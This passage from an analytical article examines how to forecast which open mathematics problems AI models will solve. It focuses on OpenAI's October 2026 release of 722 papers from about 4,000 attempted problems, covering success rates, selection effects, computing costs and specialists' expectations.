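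A control group would provide a better test. Epoch AI could draw another 68 open problems at random from the rest of the website and run the same models on them with the same budget. With samples this small, the comparison would probably detect a difference only if Astra solved at least about one in six of the random problems.

The selection also did not help predict which problems would be solved first, because Bloom did not rank the 68. Repeated failures by Astra did not mean that a problem would stay unsolved, although a forecaster in early September could reasonably have considered them a better guide and ruled out the problems it had tried several times. By October 29, 12 of the 63 problems that Astra had failed to solve had solutions, including at least five that it had failed on between two and five times.

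## OpenAI's attempt on about 4,000 open problems

Many of the October solutions to Bloom's 68 problems came from the largest attempt on open mathematics that any company has disclosed. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers written by an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups. Counting each group as one result gives a rate of 9.3%, several times the 1% to 3% rate of earlier AI systems on Erdős problems.

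The model produced almost all the results as a single agent working from a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). In September, OpenAI had used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing power to solve one famous problem about fluid flow (Navier–Stokes). In principle, modest effort spread over thousands of problems is more useful to a forecaster than a large effort on one, because it produces failures as well as successes.

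### What counts as a result

Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 results in this release as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, leaving about 10% for other kinds of progress. The success rate depends heavily on which of these a forecaster counts.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any result | 372 | 9.3% |
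| Full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |

Some questions have no clear line between progress and a solution. One paper in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, concerns the exponent that governs how long it takes to multiply large matrices. It lowers the upper bound on that exponent to 9/4, but many researchers hope the true value is 2. Another paper rules out five colours as the answer to the plane-colouring question on Bloom's list. This settles one of the list's three conjectures about the question, but the answer could still be six or seven.

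The results with complete Lean proofs are the safest to count. OpenAI warns in its release notes that some of the others "could have issues", and within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for research at this level, and removing three results would lower the overall rate only to 9.2%. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) put the total at 377 on October 19, which may reflect later additions or a different way of counting.

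The results are also not all independent of one another. One concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if a given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new papers in the release, so an error in either would invalidate this proof too.

### What OpenAI disclosed

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power behind the results, and statistics on the number of problems attempted. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI also published the prompts for those ten results. The announcement does not name the problems the model failed on or explain how OpenAI chose the 4,000. Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the solved problems, complained about this in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions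 to 100+ solutions* (2026), calling information on selection and failure rates "a necessary requirement for any serious scientific discussion" of OpenAI's tools.

The total of about 4,000 partly addresses Tao's complaint about unreported failures, because anyone can use it to calculate an overall success rate. But without the names of the unsolved problems, nobody can look up how old they are or how many people have worked on them, and so find out what separates them from the solved ones.

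It is also unclear whether the 4,000 are typical open problems. OpenAI could have taken every problem from published lists or kept only those that looked promising, which would give the same model a higher success rate. OpenAI has not released the model, so outside researchers cannot check by running it on their own list. TechSpot reports that an advisory group of mathematicians asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on closed models, and that OpenAI declined.

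The published costs have a similar gap. OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. That average leaves out failed attempts. The model tried nearly eleven problems for each result, so if failures cost as much as successes, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 with failures included. The budget also varied between problems. The most celebrated result, on the Riemann zeta function, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took far more computing power than average.

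### Three rates that cannot be compared

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an early version of Astra. Finding them took about $2,000 worth of tokens, or $200 per result, but OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the model had failed on other major problems, in a comment that the blogger thezvi included in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

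In *OpenAI, updated* (2026), a post on his blog Persiflage, the number theorist Frank Calegari repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten solutions. That would be a success rate of 2%, and it would raise the cost to about $10,000 per result, again assuming that failures cost as much as successes.

The rumour is unconfirmed, and the success rate may be higher than ten in 500, or 2%. OpenAI described the ten as "a selection", and a reader of Calegari's blog had heard that the company held plenty of unreleased results. If so, 2% is only the share of attempts that OpenAI chose to publicise.

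Leech and colleagues also contrast the October rate with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. One model could produce both rates on different sets of problems, so the lower October rate does not mean that the later model was worse. For example, a model that solved 45% of 100 promising problems and 8.4% of 3,900 others would solve 9.3% of the combined list.

An experiment by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic shows how much the success rate depends on the choice of problems. After the August release, Alpöge gave the ten problems to Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five within a day. That 50% rate is more than five times the October rate, but it does not show that Fable is better at mathematics, because an AI system had just solved all ten problems, which is a strong sign that another system could. Success is rarer on problems that nobody has solved,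 thezvi notes.

### Which problems did the model solve?

A problem's field is the easiest feature to check, but the published counts cover only successes. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists 40 of the results under theoretical computer science and 37, about 10% of the total, under combinatorics, where earlier AI successes had clustered. Without the number of problems tried in each field, neither that share nor the earlier cluster is much evidence of how hard combinatorics is for AI. The model got results on 18.5% of the combinatorics problems, about twice its overall rate, if 200 of the 4,000 problems were in that field, but on only 3.7% if 1,000 were.

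Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, looked through the group theory part of the release and thought it contained almost all the major open problems in the field. That suggests a rate far above 9.3% for famous problems in group theory. But Wu was reading a list of solved problems, which makes it easy to forget the missing ones, though Wu did notice that the Whitehead conjecture was missing. A list of major problems from a survey written before October would allow a fairer count.

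Solutions can also cross fields in ways that are hard to predict. The solutions to two of OpenAI's problems used a technique that Roman Sauer recognised from two papers Sauer had inspired or co-written. Sauer had used the technique in unexpected places before, but thought these two problems "could not be farther apart".

Fame provides better evidence because OpenAI did not compile the list used to judge it. The website Proof Atlas ranks open problems from all of mathematics, and by Leech and colleagues' count, the model solved 90 of the top 500. The ranking measures importance as rated by AI systems, which is probably related to mathematicians' views but is not a measure of difficulty.

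The model got results on 90 of the 500 highly ranked problems, or 18%. If all 500 were among the 4,000 problems, it got results on only about 8% of the other 3,500. If OpenAI left some of the 500 out, the gap is wider, because the 90 successes came from fewer than 500 problems. The highly ranked problems were therefore at least twice as likely to be among the successes. One would expect the opposite if importance made a problem much harder for AI.

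OpenAI may have devoted more resources to important problems, as it apparently did with the zeta function. It may also have published partial progress on famous problems while leaving out minor results on obscure ones. Famous problems may also actually be easier for a model in some ways, since they tend to have precise statements and a large literature. The comparison also assumes that the ranking predates the release, because an AI system that had read about the release might rank a newly solved problem higher.

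### Recent progress and counterexamples

The August release provides a little evidence on whether it matters how long a problem has gone without progress. OpenAI first said the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that this was inaccurate, and OpenAI changed the wording. The new bound on how tightly balls can fit together in high-dimensional spaces depends on an argument from a 2016 paper. The key step in another proof, about groups that simpler groups cannot approximate, combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019.

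A third proof, about games whose players share quantum states, builds on a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Henry Yuen. At least three of the ten problems therefore had fairly recent partial results that a forecaster could have found beforehand, as HAWK did. Such results would help predict success only if they were less common among the problems Astra failed to solve, which OpenAI has not named.

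Counterexamples account for 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, which is a smaller share than Gowers's remark about the most famous AI solutions might suggest. Most of the other results are general proofs. The 21% figure can't show whether problems with counterexamples are easier for AI, because nobody knows how many of the 4,000 problems have one.

### What specialists had expected

The result that most surprised specialists concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis states that the real part is always exactly 1/2. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros in a strip of fixed width, only in a sliver that narrows as the imaginary part grows. OpenAI's model proved, in a 199-page paper with a Lean version, that none of these zeros has a real part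 above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

One consequence is a limit on how far the number of primes below x can differ from its predicted value. The new limit is roughly x^(7/8), whereas the full Riemann hypothesis would give roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, these limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

Tim Santens had thought a result like this was "complete science fiction". Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that one would. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

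Experts can judge in advance that a problem is hard because they believe it needs new concepts, but here that belief was wrong. The model succeeded by connecting known ideas, which is close to what Gowers expects language models to do well. Brian's hypergraph problem had involved a milder version of the same mistake.

Other specialists were wrong about timing. Wu had expected AI to solve the major problems of group theory, but perhaps a year later than it did. Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem about quantum games about a month before Astra's solution came out, and it made little progress, which turned out to be a poor guide to what the next model would do.

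These reactions do not show that specialists as a group forecast badly. People write about problems that were unexpectedly solved, but nobody is surprised that one of the other 3,600 or so is still open. Someone who had given each of the 4,000 problems a 5% chance of being solved would have expected 200 solutions, close to the roughly 234 full solutions OpenAI reported, and might still have been surprised by each one. To judge the specialists fairly, we would need probabilities they wrote down before October, including for the problems that stayed open.

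### The Riemann hypothesis

In August, Brown said that OpenAI's model had solved no Millennium Prize problems "yet", and that OpenAI had not spent much on each problem. Two of the Millennium Prize problems were then solved, Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Alpöge's proof with Claude came about six weeks after OpenAI's partial result.

If Calegari was right that experts had expected the weaker statement to be proved only together with the full hypothesis, a forecaster in October could have taken the partial result as a sign that a full proof might be close. But the forecaster also had some reason to think the new method might get no further than 7/8 for decades, because OpenAI's model had stopped there. If the Riemann hypothesis was on OpenAI's list of 4,000 problems, it would have counted as partial progress at best, even though another company's models solved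 it soon afterwards.

At about the same time, Alessandro Masullo announced a human proof of a more general statement. If the proof is correct, it suggests that people had also been close. Calegari is sceptical of it in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), but adds, "I could be wrong!"

Calegari also does not know how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill in using AI and how much from better models and more computing power. This matters for forecasting because the October rate comes almost entirely from one agent and one prompt per problem. If skill accounts for much of the difference, a more skilled user may be able to get OpenAI's model to solve some of the problems it failed to solve.
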